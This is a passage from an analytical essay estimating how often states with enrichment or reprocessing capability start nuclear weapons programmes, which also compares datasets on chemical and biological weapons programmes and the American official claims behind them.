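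Other corrections raise the figure. On Singh and Way's dates, Australia, Egypt and Libya began seeking a weapon before they opened a plant, so they do not belong among the states whose capability came first. Removing them leaves four of 12, or 33%. Jo and Gartzke date many programmes from a noticeable increase in nuclear activity, which may also exclude some states whose capability came first. Building an ENR plant can be part of such an increase, and construction always precedes operation, so this rule tends to date the programme before the plant whatever the government intended. On their dates, Brazil's programme starts in 1978 and its first plant in 1979, a gap too small to establish which came first. Counting Brazil among the states whose capability came first would change the share from four of 15 to five of 16, or 31%.

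These corrections leave the share at roughly three in ten, about half the share for all ENR states. With so few states, recoding one case can change the share by several percentage points.

Enrichment or reprocessing plants and weapons programmes can also have a common cause. Whitlark and Mehta found in a statistical analysis of many countries that alliances, long-running rivalries and economic capacity help explain which states acquire enrichment and reprocessing technology, while energy consumption and access to energy markets generally do not. A government that faces a dangerous neighbour may therefore build a plant and seek a bomb for the same reason, even if neither decision causes the other.

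McKinney found similar but weaker evidence. In models covering 5,840 state-years, a state with a nuclear-armed neighbour was more likely to acquire at least a laboratory-scale plant, with odds about 2.7 times as high in one model. The effect was weaker for larger plants, and it shrank and lost statistical significance when she included neighbours with commercial-scale plants. She warns against taking the findings at face value, because she had to leave out several variables that probably matter, including each state's energy needs.

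Whether to count states whose weapons programme came before their first plant depends on the question. Those cases are irrelevant to a government considering whether to sell enrichment technology to a country with no weapons programme, so the share of about three in ten is the better starting point. An analyst who has just discovered a plant and wants to know whether a weapons programme lies behind it needs to include them, because they are the kind of case the analyst is looking for. Of the 32 states, ten (31%) had a programme under way when their first plant opened, or 12 (38%) if India and Iran are counted.

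For a plant that has been open for years, the relevant figure is the share of capable states seeking a weapon at a given moment. McKinney's table gives 543 state-years, up to 2002, in which a state had an ENR plant of some size and either had not yet built a bomb or had given its bombs up. The count includes the year a state acquired its first weapon. On Jo and Gartzke's dates, a weapons programme was under way in 174 of those state-years, or 32%. This is about half the share of ENR states that *ever* sought a weapon.

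The rate also fell sharply after 1990. Up to 1990, capable states without a bomb had a programme under way in 39% of their state-years. From 1991 to 2002 the figure was 16%, and almost all of it came from Iran and North Korea. Counting Libya, as Singh and Way do, raises the later figure to 23%. The rate fell partly because some programmes ended and partly because states leave the group when they build a weapon. The later period is a more useful guide to the present, although it contains few programmes.

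### Hedging and the case of Japan

All these shares depend on distinguishing states that sought a weapon from states that did not, and hedging makes that harder. Whitlark and Mehta argue that the non-proliferation system makes hedging attractive. The NPT does not forbid its members to enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium for peaceful purposes, so a government can legally and openly reduce the time it would need to build a bomb. A state caught running a secret weapons programme, however, risks sanctions, sabotage or an attack on its plants.

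Japan is the hardest case to classify. Its only recorded weapons programme ran from 1943 to 1945. It had its first ENR plant in 1968 and has run at least one continuously since 1975. Fuhrmann and Tkach think Japan may have developed the technology to keep the option of a bomb open, but they do not code its plants as military, because no weapons programme was under way. Whitlark and Mehta describe Japan as perhaps the most advanced latent state and its current aims as purely civilian.

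A country that wants only a secure fuel supply could build the same plants and accept the same inspections as one that also wants the option of a bomb, so the plants are not enough to establish its motives. Internal records might help, for example if they showed officials defending an uneconomic plant because of its military value. Even then the motives might be mixed, since a finance ministry, a power company and a defence ministry can support the same plant for different reasons.

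Hedging does not count as pursuit in these shares, so Japan is classed as not having sought a bomb since 1945. Adding Japan to Singh and Way's list would raise the share among ENR states only from 59% to 63%, but a coder who did so would have to consider other states on the same terms. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* names Argentina, Iran, Germany, Spain and Taiwan among the countries that have used their ability to build a bomb to deter threats or gain political influence. Whitlark and Mehta say that West Germany used its latent capacity to bargain hard with the United States over giving up nuclear weapons. Adding Japan, Germany and Spain would bring the total to 22 of 32 states, or 69%.

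A figure of 69% would be a poor prior for the existence of a weapons programme, because it would include governments that chose not to start one. It is better to record hedging separately, but nobody has a reliable count of hedging states because a successful hedge may leave behind only a civilian industry. Some states also change their aims. Whitlark and Mehta describe Taiwan as having moved back and forth between energy and weapons, so a single label for its whole nuclear history would be wrong for part of it.

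### Capable states in 2026

If latency by itself makes a state safer, more governments have a reason to build enrichment or reprocessing plants without going on to build a bomb. Fuhrmann and Tkach tested whether latency has this effect, using data on pairs of states from 1945 to 2000. With other factors held at their average values, a state that had such a plant but no bomb was nearly 40% less likely to be the target of a militarised dispute. The relationship remained when they controlled for active weapons programmes. They call the evidence preliminary and warn that latency may not be the cause. Whitlark and Mehta say their own research suggests the deterrent benefits may be overstated.

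Fuhrmann has since developed the idea into a theory of latent nuclear deterrence, or deterrence without weapons. An attacker may hold back because the other state could respond by building a bomb, or could build one during a long conflict and use it. Uncertainty about what it faces may also deter the attacker. In an August 2026 interview, Fuhrmann said that for this deterrence to succeed, the state must be able to make fissile material and reassure others that it is not already set on building a weapon, and the stakes must be high enough to make its threat believable. He considers Germany, the Netherlands and Japan particularly well placed.

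A state that follows this strategy well needs to reassure others, which gives it a reason to keep its plants open to inspection and avoid a weapons programme. It therefore lowers the base rate, because it adds to the number of capable states but not to the number that seek a bomb. It may also hint occasionally that it could build a bomb, and outsiders may mistake the hint for a decision to build one.

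Newer versions of the dataset add plants but still end in 2012. The 2015 article covered 241 plants from 1939 to 2012, and *Nuclear Latency Dataset* (Fuhrmann 2016) lists 253 for the same period. By McKinney's dates, nine states without nuclear weapons had a plant in 2012: Algeria, Brazil, Egypt, Germany, Iran, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa and South Korea. Singh and Way's dates, which run to 2009, show only Iran still pursuing a weapon. One of the nine states (11%) was therefore seeking a weapon in 2012 if Iran's programme was still active, and none was if it had stopped.

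RSIS's *Nuclear Latency is Not Nuclear Proliferation* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, lists Argentina, Brazil, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan as states without nuclear weapons that enrich uranium today. It says none of them intends to build a bomb. All but the Netherlands are on Jo and Gartzke's list of states that once had a weapons programme. By that list, 80% of the group has sought a weapon, but if RSIS is right, none is seeking one now. The German and Japanese programmes ended in 1945, and the Argentine and Brazilian programmes, if they were weapons programmes, ended in 1990.

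RSIS treats Iran separately and notes that it has enriched uranium to 60%. Whitlark and Mehta expect other states to follow Iran's path, because a government can build up enrichment while leaving open whether to build a bomb. They point to Saudi Arabia, which has shown interest in matching Iran's capability.

Other governments have commercial reasons to enrich uranium. According to RSIS, Russia has over 40% of the world's enrichment capacity, and an American ban on imports of Russian enriched uranium takes effect in 2028. Many small reactors now in development will also need fuel enriched to between 5% and 20%. Pakistan and the Netherlands both had their first plants in 1973, and a state that builds one mainly because it fears losing its fuel supply has more in common with the Netherlands. If most new ENR states are building plants for that reason, the historical share will overstate how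 many of them want a bomb, though it may not if most are copying Iran.

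## How the yearly chance of starting a nuclear programme varies

Between 1954 and 2000, an average of about one in 400 states without a nuclear weapons programme started one each year. This estimate comes from Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, a study of whether nuclear power stations make a weapons programme more likely. His data cover the years in which a state had no weapons programme and record whether it began to pursue a weapon the following year. The rates he reports imply 15 starts in 6,198 state-years, or 0.24% a year.

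To turn an annual rate into a chance over several years, it is easiest to work out the chance that nothing happens. If h is the annual start rate, a state gets through one year without starting a programme with probability 1 − h, and through T years with probability (1 − h)^T. The chance of a start at some point in those T years is therefore

1 − (1 − h)^T

If a state has a constant 0.5% chance each year of starting a programme, its chance of starting one within 30 years is 1 − 0.995^30, or about 14%. Multiplying 0.5% by 30 gives nearly the same answer, 15%, but at 5% a year multiplication gives an impossible 150%, while the formula gives 79%. At the observed rate of 0.24%, a state without a programme had about a 7% chance of starting one within 30 years.

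The risk was not constant, but even if it had been constant and equal across states, 15 starts would be compatible with a true rate from about 0.14% to 0.40% a year (a 95% confidence interval). Over 30 years, that is a chance of between 4% and 11%.

### Starts by decade

Weapons programmes started most often in the 1970s. By Jo and Gartzke's dates, at least eight began in that decade, in Argentina, Brazil, India (its second), Iran, Iraq, Pakistan, South Africa and South Korea. Four began in the 1950s, no more than two in the 1960s, four in the 1980s and none from 1990 to 2002. Miller uses an updated version of Singh and Way's dates, which includes one late start, by Syria in 2000.

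Miller's data cover about 132 states in an average year. Using that number for every year gives a start rate of about 0.6% a year in the 1970s, 0.3% in the 1980s, and below 0.1% from 1990 to 2000, even with Syria included. These figures are rough because the number of states grew over the period, so the true rate was somewhat higher in the early decades and lower in the late ones. The differences between decades are still large. A state facing the 1970s rate for 30 years would have about a 17% chance of starting a programme, compared with about 2% at the 1990s rate.

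Müller and Schmidt's count of weapons activity, cited in *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle and the Proliferation “Danger Zone”*, also shows a decline. Before the NPT opened for signature in 1968, 24 of 58 economically capable states (41%) engaged in some nuclear weapons activity. Afterwards, 13 of 83 did (16%). The treaty may have contributed to the decline, but the rate at which states started programmes did not peak until the decade after 1968.

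### Threats, industry and foreign help

Researchers use regression to compare states that differ in one respect while allowing for other differences. Singh and Way, and Jo and Gartzke, tested whether a state's security, politics and technology help explain weapons programmes. Miller takes several political factors from this literature, including a long-running rivalry, recent military disputes, a nuclear-armed ally, openness to trade and the type of regime, because earlier studies found them significant. The security argument is that a government with a dangerous rival has more to gain from a bomb, while one with a nuclear-armed ally has less need for its own.

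Industrial capacity has a large effect. In one of Miller's models, the odds of starting a programme in a given year were 7.24 times as high for states with industrial capacity as for those without it. The model used Singh and Way's yes-or-no measure, which is based on steel production and electricity. Odds and probabilities are nearly equal when they are this small, so the annual probability can be multiplied by the same factor. If a state without industrial capacity had a 0.1% chance of starting a programme each year, an otherwise similar state with it would have a chance of about 0.7%. Over 30 years, their chances would be about 3% and nearly 20%. Some of the difference is unsurprising, because a government with no steel industry and little electricity is unlikely to be able to build a bomb and so has little reason to try.

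Civilian nuclear aid is also associated with weapons programmes. Fuhrmann found that states with more agreements on peaceful nuclear cooperation were more likely to seek weapons, and that this was also true for agreements specifically about nuclear power. According to Miller, other studies have linked the pursuit or acquisition of weapons to transfers of sensitive technology and to IAEA technical aid on the fuel cycle. It is hard to tell whether the aid causes the programmes, because a government that already wants a bomb has a reason to sign such agreements.

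Forecasters can use a factor without knowing whether it is a cause. But the factors overlap, since industrial states sign more nuclear agreements and states with rivals may seek more nuclear aid. Multiplying a base rate by separate factors for industry, aid and rivalry would therefore count some of the same risk two or three times, unless all three were estimated in the same model.

### Nuclear energy programmes

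Governments selling power reactors have worried since the 1940s that their customers might use the technology for weapons. An energy programme trains nuclear engineers, produces plutonium in spent fuel, and gives a government a civilian reason to want enrichment or reprocessing. If these advantages matter much, states with energy programmes should start weapons programmes more often. Miller tested this with two definitions of an energy programme and got opposite results.

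| Power reactors in the state | State-years | Starts implied | Annual start rate | Chance over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None operating | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% | 7% |
| At least one operating | 592 | 1 | 0.17% | 5% |
| None operating or under construction | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% | 6% |
| At least one operating or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% | 14% |

States with nuclear energy started weapons programmes slightly less often than other states if only operating reactors count, but about two and a half times as often if reactors under construction count too. Both comparisons use the same 15 starts. The result reverses because of 188 state-years in which a state was building a power reactor but had none running, which only the second comparison counts as years with nuclear energy. Three weapons programmes began in those years, a rate of 1.6% a year.

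Argentina, whose aims are disputed, was the only country with a power reactor already running when it began its weapons programme. Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan had begun building power reactors before their programmes started. The rates imply three such countries rather than four, probably because Miller's data require the reactor to come at least a year before the programme. Iran is also a doubtful case, because construction at Bushehr began in 1975 but stopped during the war with Iraq, and the weapons programme started during that war.

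WISE International, an anti-nuclear campaign group, accuses Miller of playing down the higher figure. It was replying to a nuclear advocate who had cited the article as proof that nuclear power makes a country *less* likely to seek weapons, a claim the article doesn't support. WISE is right that one of Miller's own definitions more than doubles the annual rate, but wrong to call the difference statistically significant by the usual standard. Miller reports a p-value of 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05, which means that a gap this large would appear about one time in ten even if reactors made no difference.

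A result that misses this threshold does not show that the two groups face the same risk. With four starts in one group and 11 in the other, a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 0.6 to 8.5, so the data are compatible with anything from a modest reduction in risk to a very large increase. Miller writes that energy states have not been "significantly" more likely to seek weapons, and he acknowledges that his tests have limited statistical power. The Belfer Center's online summary of his article omits "significantly" and says only that they are not more likely.

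Miller ran nine regressions, using three measures of energy programmes and three sets of controls. Seven gave a negative estimate for energy programmes, and none gave an estimate distinguishable from zero at the 95% level. Under the broader definition, controlling for wealth and industry reduced the increase in the odds to 40%. An increase of that size would raise an annual rate of 0.20% to 0.28%, and the chance over 30 years from about 6% to 8%. Miller got similar results when he used Jo and Gartzke's list of programmes, Bleek's list, or only the years after 1968. Leaving out Iran also weakened the raw association considerably.

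Miller and WISE are partly answering different questions. An analyst who knows only that a state is building a power reactor should use the higher raw rate, even if it is higher because industrial states build reactors. Once the analyst has allowed for the state's industry, the reactor adds much less to the estimate. A government deciding whether to sell a reactor needs the estimate that allows for industry, because the sale won't change the buyer's steel output.

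WISE also objects to how Miller classifies some countries. He counts ten of the 17 states that pursued weapons after 1954 as having an energy programme at some point during the pursuit, and WISE would add Australia and Iraq. Neither had a power reactor under construction, so both fall outside his definition. But WISE's objection to the definition itself is reasonable, because a government can use an interest in nuclear power as cover without building a power station. Khidhir Hamza, a scientist in Iraq's weapons programme, described a 1973 decision to acquire a research reactor and reprocessing facilities on the pretext of preparing for nuclear power.

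Fuhrmann and Miller may reach different conclusions about peaceful nuclear help because they classify some countries differently. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Fuhrmann counts them as recipients of nuclear cooperation, while Miller counts them as states without an energy programme.

### Detection and sanctions

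Miller offers two reasons why energy programmes might not lead to more weapons programmes despite the technical help they provide. Foreign intelligence agencies watch energy programmes closely, and a state that relies on nuclear power has more to lose from sanctions.

He tests the first with 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of 15 countries that were pursuing weapons. Analysts underestimated the weapons programme in 14.8% of assessments of countries with a power reactor operating or under construction, compared with 51.5% for other countries. But they overestimated it in 48.1% of assessments of the first group and 15.2% of the second. By subtraction, they were right in 37% and 33% of assessments respectively, so the data don't establish that they judged the first group more accurately. They were more suspicious of that group, however, and excessive suspicion may still discourage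 a government from starting a weapons programme.

Iraq shows how a programme without power reactors could escape notice. After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq turned to enrichment and acquired much of the technology without outsiders noticing. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and judged that the country would depend on a foreign supplier for a sizeable reactor, preferably a power reactor. Miller estimates that Iraq was probably only a few years from a rudimentary weapon when the 1991 Gulf War ended the effort.

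The United States also imposed sanctions more often on weapons programmes in states with nuclear energy. These states were under American sanctions in 29% of the years in which they pursued a weapon, compared with 8.9% for other pursuing states. The difference remained when Miller allowed for each state's relations with the United States and for the stricter sanctions laws after 1976. He also argues that sanctions do more harm to states with nuclear energy, because many rely on foreign fuel. When he wrote, 31 countries had nuclear energy programmes but only 12 made fuel rods for light-water reactors, the most common kind.

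Taiwan is an example of this dependence. At a 1977 meeting about American pressure, most officials said that Taiwan had to accept Washington's demands because nuclear plants would soon supply half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Sweden originally planned to produce plutonium for weapons as a by-product of its power programme. By the 1960s it was relying on American heavy water, and then on designs that needed American enriched uranium, which made a weapons programme harder to combine with nuclear power. Both countries were friendly to the United States, as were Miller's other two examples, Japan and South Korea, and he presents all four as easy cases for his argument.

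Other governments were less constrained. France, India, Pakistan and South Africa all obtained weapons while they had energy programmes. The United States threatened no sanctions against France, and it waived its sanctions on India and Pakistan when other interests took priority. South African leaders expected sanctions over apartheid to continue whether or not they pursued the bomb. The threat of losing nuclear trade may therefore restrain a state only when its supplier is willing to carry it out. American suppliers had also lost much of the market by 2017, when they had export contracts for only four of about 60 reactors under construction worldwide.

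Miller also examined whether an energy programme helps a state that is already pursuing a weapon to get one. Four of nine such states with energy programmes succeeded (44%), compared with three of eight without (37.5%). Moving North Korea, which briefly had power reactors under construction, from the second group to the first changes the rates to 50% and 29%. With Bleek's dates, and North Korea left in the second group, the states without energy programmes did better, by 60% to 50%. Because the direction of the difference depends on whose dates are used, these rates are weak evidence about whether an energy programme helps a state get a bomb.

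### A danger zone at middling capability

In *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle and the Proliferation “Danger Zone”*, Stephen Herzog argues that risk peaks at middling capability. His argument relies on an index that scores each state from zero to ten. Enrichment and reprocessing can each add up to two points, and six other elements, such as uranium mining and power reactors, can each add up to one. Larger plants score higher, and scores also rise with a plant's years of operation, up to ten years.

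He scored 14 states at important moments in their nuclear histories. South Africa scored 4.4 in 1982, by which time it had assembled two bombs. North Korea scored 5.5 when it first tested in 2006, and Israel scored 5.7 in 1979, when an American satellite detected what may have been an Israeli test. India in 1974 and Pakistan in 1990 both scored 6.5. His danger zone, from 4.4 to 6.5, spans these five scores. Libya, Syria and Iraq all scored below it when their efforts ended, while Argentina (7.2) and Brazil (6.6) had passed it by the time they joined the NPT.

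The scores describe states at about the time they acquired a weapon, which may be decades after they decided to seek one. Pakistan began its programme in 1972 and entered Herzog's data 18 years later. The index therefore gives little information about when governments *start* weapons programmes. Calculating a start rate for the zone would also require counting all the years that states spent inside it without seeking a bomb, which can't be done with a sample of 14 states chosen for their importance.

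Advanced states also look safe partly because of how the scoring works. A state that keeps its plants open gains points for operating experience, so a government that never seeks a weapon may leave the zone by waiting. India's score rose from 6.5 in 1974 to 9.4 in 1998, after it already had the bomb. This matters for Herzog's suggestion, which he calls controversial, that other countries might help Iran through the zone to full mastery of the fuel cycle under strict inspection. If advanced states are safe because the ones that wanted a bomb built it earlier, giving Iran more technology would not make it safer. Herzog expects high-scoring states to stay without weapons only while the norm against proliferation stays strong and their security does not change dramatically.

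### How well the usual variables predict

Bell (2016), in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, tested 31 variables that earlier studies had treated as significant causes. He used three methods. Extreme bounds analysis repeats a regression with many combinations of other variables to check whether a result holds. Cross-validation fits a model to some of the cases and tests how well it predicts the others. Random forests combine many decision trees, which repeatedly split the data, and can find complicated patterns that ordinary regression would miss. Only a minority of the variables explained past proliferation well, and even fewer improved predictions.

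Solingen and Malnight (2023), in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies*, call Bell's results "damning" because no variable consistently explained or predicted proliferation. The models predicted left-out cases poorly, and the standard variables added little to an extremely simple model. This isn't surprising, because Miller's data contain only 15 starts, about half the number of variables Bell tested. A common rule of thumb is to have about ten events for each variable in a model, so 15 starts can support one or two variables.

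A weak result may also come from a poor measure of a real cause. Solingen and Malnight give trade openness as an example. They think the ruling coalition's desire to join the world economy is what matters, and trade figures can miss this. South Korea's Park Chung-hee adopted an outward-looking policy in 1964, when the country still traded little. Solingen and Malnight argue that since the 1970s governments have tended to give up nuclear weapons when they embraced the global economy. None of Bell's 31 variables measures ruling coalitions directly, so his tests do not rule out this explanation. But it rests on comparisons of individual countries, and nobody has turned it into a start rate that an analyst could apply to a new case.

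Kaplow and Gartzke (2016), in *Predicting Proliferation*, are more optimistic. They also judge theories by how well they predict cases left out of the model, and they report a set of "triggers", conditions that make states most likely to move from latent capability to a weapons programme. Such triggers would be very useful to an analyst watching a state with an enrichment plant. But a model built on the known weapons programmes is still based on few cases, and very few new programmes have begun since its publication, which would be the best test.

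### Adjusting the rate for one state

For a state with an enrichment plant and no weapons programme, the worldwide rate of 0.24% a year implies about a 2% chance of starting one in the next ten years, but that rate includes many states with little nuclear industry. By Jo and Gartzke's and McKinney's dates, four states other than the two superpowers opened an enrichment or reprocessing plant and later began their first weapons programme: Argentina, France, North Korea and South Africa. Up to 2002, capable states without a bomb spent 369 state-years with no programme under way, so the start rate is about 1.1% a year, or roughly 10% over ten years. Excluding Argentina and North Korea, the two doubtful cases, lowers the ten-year chance to about 5%. Counting states that restarted an old programme would raise the estimate.

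A second adjustment, for the time period, is reasonable but less certain. All four of those programmes began before 1990, and the worldwide start rate in the 1990s was less than a third of its average for 1954 to 2000. If the rate for capable states fell by the same proportion, the 10% becomes about 3%, but we have too few recent cases to check that assumption. A group with 300 state-years and no starts could have a true rate as high as 1% a year, so a decade without a new programme among capable states does not show that the risk has gone.

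An analyst might reasonably put the chance higher for a state with a hostile neighbour and lower for one with a nuclear-armed ally, but no group of states matched on capability, period, rivalry and alliance contains enough programme starts to estimate by how much. For a capable state without a programme today, the historical record supports a 3% to 10% chance of starting one over ten years.

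## Chemical and biological weapons programmes

Chemical weapons are much easier to make than nuclear weapons, yet about the same share of states has pursued them. In the stricter of two datasets, 21 states (about 11%) have pursued or possessed chemical weapons since 1946, and 11 (6%) have had a biological weapons programme. In the more inclusive dataset, the shares are 22% for chemical weapons and 10% for biological weapons. These are shares of all states, because researchers seem to have no list of states able to make chemical or biological weapons that is comparable to the dataset of enrichment and reprocessing plants used for nuclear weapons.

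The inclusive dataset comes from *Poor Man's Atomic Bomb?* (Horowitz and Narang 2014), which examines whether states treat chemical and biological weapons as substitutes for nuclear ones. (This is Neil Narang, not the Narang who classified strategies of nuclear proliferation.) The stricter dataset comes from Poor Toulabi's doctoral dissertation, *The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb* (2021). He began with the earlier list, traced its claims to their original sources where he could, and then searched more widely. He also reprints the earlier tables, so readers can compare the two datasets state by state.

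| | Horowitz and Narang, 1945–2000 | Same, without entries ending in 1945 | Poor Toulabi, 1946–2010, totals in his text | Same, counted from his tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursued chemical weapons | 33 | 33 | 17 | 18 |
| Possessed chemical weapons | 31 | 24 | 18 | 19 |
| Either | 49 | 42 | not given | 21 |
| Pursued biological weapons | 16 | 15 | 10 | 8 |
| Possessed biological weapons | 11 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
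| Either | 21 | 19 | not given | 11 |

Poor Toulabi's chemical tables list one more state in each category than his text reports, and one of his footnotes also gives 18 pursuing states. The extra state may be India, because he cannot tell whether its pursuit continued after 1946. His biological totals include American and Soviet pursuit and British possession that ended before his period begins. Without those entries, the totals fall to eight for pursuit and five for possession. He leaves China's biological status open, so the number of states with a biological programme could be 12.

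The datasets differ partly because they cover different periods. Seven of the 31 chemical possessors on the earlier list, including Germany, Japan and Greece, drop out in 1945, a year before the newer data begin. Without them, the counts of possessors are fairly close, at 24 and 19, but the counts of pursuing states are still far apart, at 33 and 18. Lists of nuclear programmes also agree more about which states had the weapon than about which tried to get it.

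### Capability recorded as pursuit

Poor Toulabi objects that the earlier study never defines pursuit or possession and gives no rules for coding them. Its data therefore reflect whatever its sources meant by such terms, which varied widely. When an official says that a country has a "chemical warfare capability", the country may have filled shells in a depot, a chemical industry that could produce nerve agent, or only troops trained to survive a gas attack. A state with a purely defensive programme may also make small amounts of an agent to test its protective equipment.

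His own rules require a decision to start a programme aimed at producing weapons or, where no decision is on record, evidence of such work. A weapon means an agent together with a means of releasing it. The rules leave room for judgement, partly because the treaties themselves define weapons by their intended use. The Chemical Weapons Convention, adopted in 1993, bans any toxic chemical for offensive military use but permits the same chemical in industry, farming, medicine and defensive research. It has no closed list of forbidden substances. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 works similarly.

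Afghanistan shows how a state can enter a dataset without a programme of its own. Horowitz and Narang record it as pursuing chemical weapons from 1982 to 1994 and cite two sources. In the first, a 1991 study, Burck and Flowerree report that the main allegation was that the Afghan government let Soviet forces store and use chemical weapons on its territory, and they judge an Afghan capability "highly unlikely". The second, a 1993 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), notes only that three earlier publications had mentioned Afghanistan. Poor Toulabi also checked those. The first called Afghanistan a "doubtful" chemical weapons state, the second repeated unproven allegations about Soviet troops, and the third included the country in a chart of nations reported to have chemical weapons. As he describes them, none of the five documents contains evidence that the Afghan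 government tried to obtain a weapon.

The entry for Angola has a similar history. Burck and Flowerree saw little reason to suspect that Angola had an offensive capability, and they linked the country to chemical warfare only through claims about Soviet or Cuban troops. Here too, the OTA report repeated an earlier mention that had used the word "doubtful".

For China the dispute is narrower, since both datasets include it as a possessor. The newer one ends China's possession in 1997, while the earlier one extends it to 2000, based on four US government documents cited on a web page of the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research centre. According to Poor Toulabi, the documents describe China's ability to mobilise its chemical industry quickly, which is latent capability. The three-year difference does not affect the share of states that ever had chemical weapons. But counting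 latent capability as possession in every case would make a base rate meaningless, because the share of capable states with weapons would be 100% whatever their governments did.

### How an allegation becomes a data point

Horowitz and Narang relied mainly on a few published compilations. When sources conflicted, they preferred US government information because it presumably drew on intelligence. The OTA list was the weakest of the compilations. It gathered countries that 11 earlier publications had linked to chemical weapons and that six had linked to biological weapons, and OTA warned readers not to treat it as authoritative. Poor Toulabi finds that the list is nonetheless the main or only source for eight entries on chemical pursuit and four on biological pursuit, although he names only seven of the eight chemical entries.

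He also says that all these entries are dated 1988 to 1993 and that the OTA report gives no basis for those dates, but the tables he reprints have earlier starting dates for Afghanistan, Angola and Ethiopia. A larger problem is that 11 of the 33 states listed as pursuing chemical weapons start in 1988, among them Brazil, Chad, Laos, Peru and the Philippines. Eleven governments on three continents are unlikely to have made the same decision in the same year. American officials were then talking a great deal about the spread of chemical weapons, so the dates probably record when the accusations appeared. Start rates by decade calculated from these data would show a wave of proliferation in the late 1980s that may never have happened.

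Later compilations also reuse earlier ones. Our World in Data's *Current chemical weapons activity* (2022) draws on several sources, including a 2008 list from the Center for Nonproliferation Studies that the 2014 study had also used. Two datasets that agree about a country may therefore rely on a single source. In *The myth of the “poor man's atomic bomb”* (2023), a peer-reviewed version of his critique, Poor Toulabi adds misread sources to the list of causes. In one example from the dissertation, the earlier dataset lists Iraq as possessing chemical weapons until 2000, although it cites the American inspectors' report that found Iraq had destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991.

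### What the stricter count may miss

The longer list has some merit because intelligence agencies sometimes know about well-hidden programmes that no open source mentions, and a researcher who ignores the agencies will miss these. Horowitz and Narang also marked some entries as doubtful because they depended on the OTA report, so a cautious reader could exclude them.

By contrast, Poor Toulabi preferred open sources whenever they conflicted with government claims he could not check. A dash in his tables can mean either that a state had no programme or that the evidence was too thin to establish one. He acknowledges that missing evidence does not prove there was no programme. Large programmes can stay hidden, as the Soviet biological programme did after the 1972 ban.

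Even with his stricter method, he found three programmes that the earlier study had overlooked: biological programmes in Canada and Israel, and a Canadian chemical programme that lasted until 1969. All three were in countries friendly to the United States, as one would expect if earlier lists relied heavily on American accusations. The states he removed were mostly developing countries in Africa, Asia and the Middle East.

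His caution could make the count too low. Twenty-one states on the earlier chemical list, excluding those that drop out in 1945, have no programme at all on his. If a quarter of them really had one, his total of states with programmes would rise from 21 to about 26, and their share of all states from 11% to 14%. If half did, the share would be about 17%. Among these states, an analyst might reasonably be more suspicious of Taiwan or Pakistan than of Chad.

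Another way to handle doubtful cases is to grade them. In a 1989 article, Elisa Harris sorted states into known, probable, possible and doubtful possessors of chemical weapons. W. Seth Carus used her approach in a 2017 overview of biological weapons programmes over the past century. He counts 23 states that had, probably had or possibly had a programme. His total is higher than 11 partly because it covers both world wars and includes the weaker grades. Poor Toulabi says Carus's findings broadly match his own, though they disagree about some countries.

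Carus estimates that active biological programmes peaked in 1990, at possibly as many as eight. The newer dataset lists six for that year, in Egypt, Iraq, Israel, North Korea, South Africa and the Soviet Union, or seven with China. In June 1990 the US Secretary of Defense, Dick Cheney, said that ten foreign countries had or might have a biological programme. Grading cases by certainty suits this evidence better than a yes or no, because a reader can count only the known cases, then add the probable ones and see how much the base rate changes.

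### American statements, 1983 to 1991

Official American estimates of chemical weapons proliferation rose through the 1980s. After a 1983 intelligence estimate leaked, newspapers reported that 13 countries besides the United States, the Soviet Union and France had chemical weapons. By 1985 the Secretary of Defense said that more than 15 countries had them. In 1990 Dick Cheney, then Secretary of Defense, said that 23 foreign countries had confirmed or suspected programmes.

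In 1989, US officials gave a figure of about 20 for the states that could make chemical weapons, for those that might be developing them and for those that had them. Poor Toulabi quotes Major-General William Burns, head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, who told a Senate committee that about 20 states had a chemical industry large enough to produce a militarily significant quantity of lethal agents, but that only "five or six" held a stockpile of that size. Poor Toulabi also quotes Richard Clarke, an assistant secretary of state, who told a conference in Canberra later that year that 22 nations had chemical weapons in their inventories, under military control and ready for use. Over the following days, he and his deputy told reporters that the same 22 were suspected of having such weapons or of being able to have them. The director of the CIA told senators that as many as 20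 states might be developing chemical weapons.

The datasets give an idea of which statement was closer.

| Source | States with chemical weapons in 1989 |
|---|---|
| Burns, significant stockpiles only | 5 or 6 |
| Poor Toulabi | 10 to 14 |
| Horowitz and Narang | 18 |
| Clarke, as first stated | 22 |

The second row is a range because the newer dataset has no starting dates for China, India, Myanmar and South Korea. Burns's figure is compatible with that range if several of these states held only small stocks. Clarke's original claim is higher than even the inclusive dataset supports.

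In 1991 Cheney told senators that 30 countries would have chemical weapons by 2000. The newer dataset lists five possessors in 2000: Israel, Libya, North Korea, Russia and Syria. The older, more inclusive dataset lists 17.

### Iran's stockpile on paper

American statements about Iran changed just as much, but downwards. US intelligence agencies sent Congress regular unclassified reports on the acquisition of unconventional weapons. In the report for the first half of 2000, they wrote that Iran had already made and stockpiled several thousand tons of chemical weapons, along with the bombs and shells to deliver them. For the first half of 2003 they wrote that Iran "likely" had a stockpile, and for the second half that it "may" have one. From 2004 they no longer mentioned stockpiles, only that Iran was still seeking technology, training and expertise that could help it produce nerve agents.

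A researcher using the report on early 2000 would have coded Iran as possessing chemical weapons, while one using the reports from 2004 onward would have coded it as pursuing them at most. Horowitz and Narang code Iran as possessing chemical weapons from 1984 until their data end in 2000. Poor Toulabi limits possession to 1987–91, around the end of the war with Iraq, whose forces repeatedly used chemical weapons against Iran.

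The reports stated as fact that Iran had a stockpile of several thousand tons, then dropped the claim within four years. A coding decision should therefore not rest on an official statement of this kind alone, however specific. The stockpile may still have been real, since Iran might have destroyed it, or the agencies might have lost a source or raised their standard of proof after inspectors found no chemical weapons in Iraq in 2003.

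### The missing denominator

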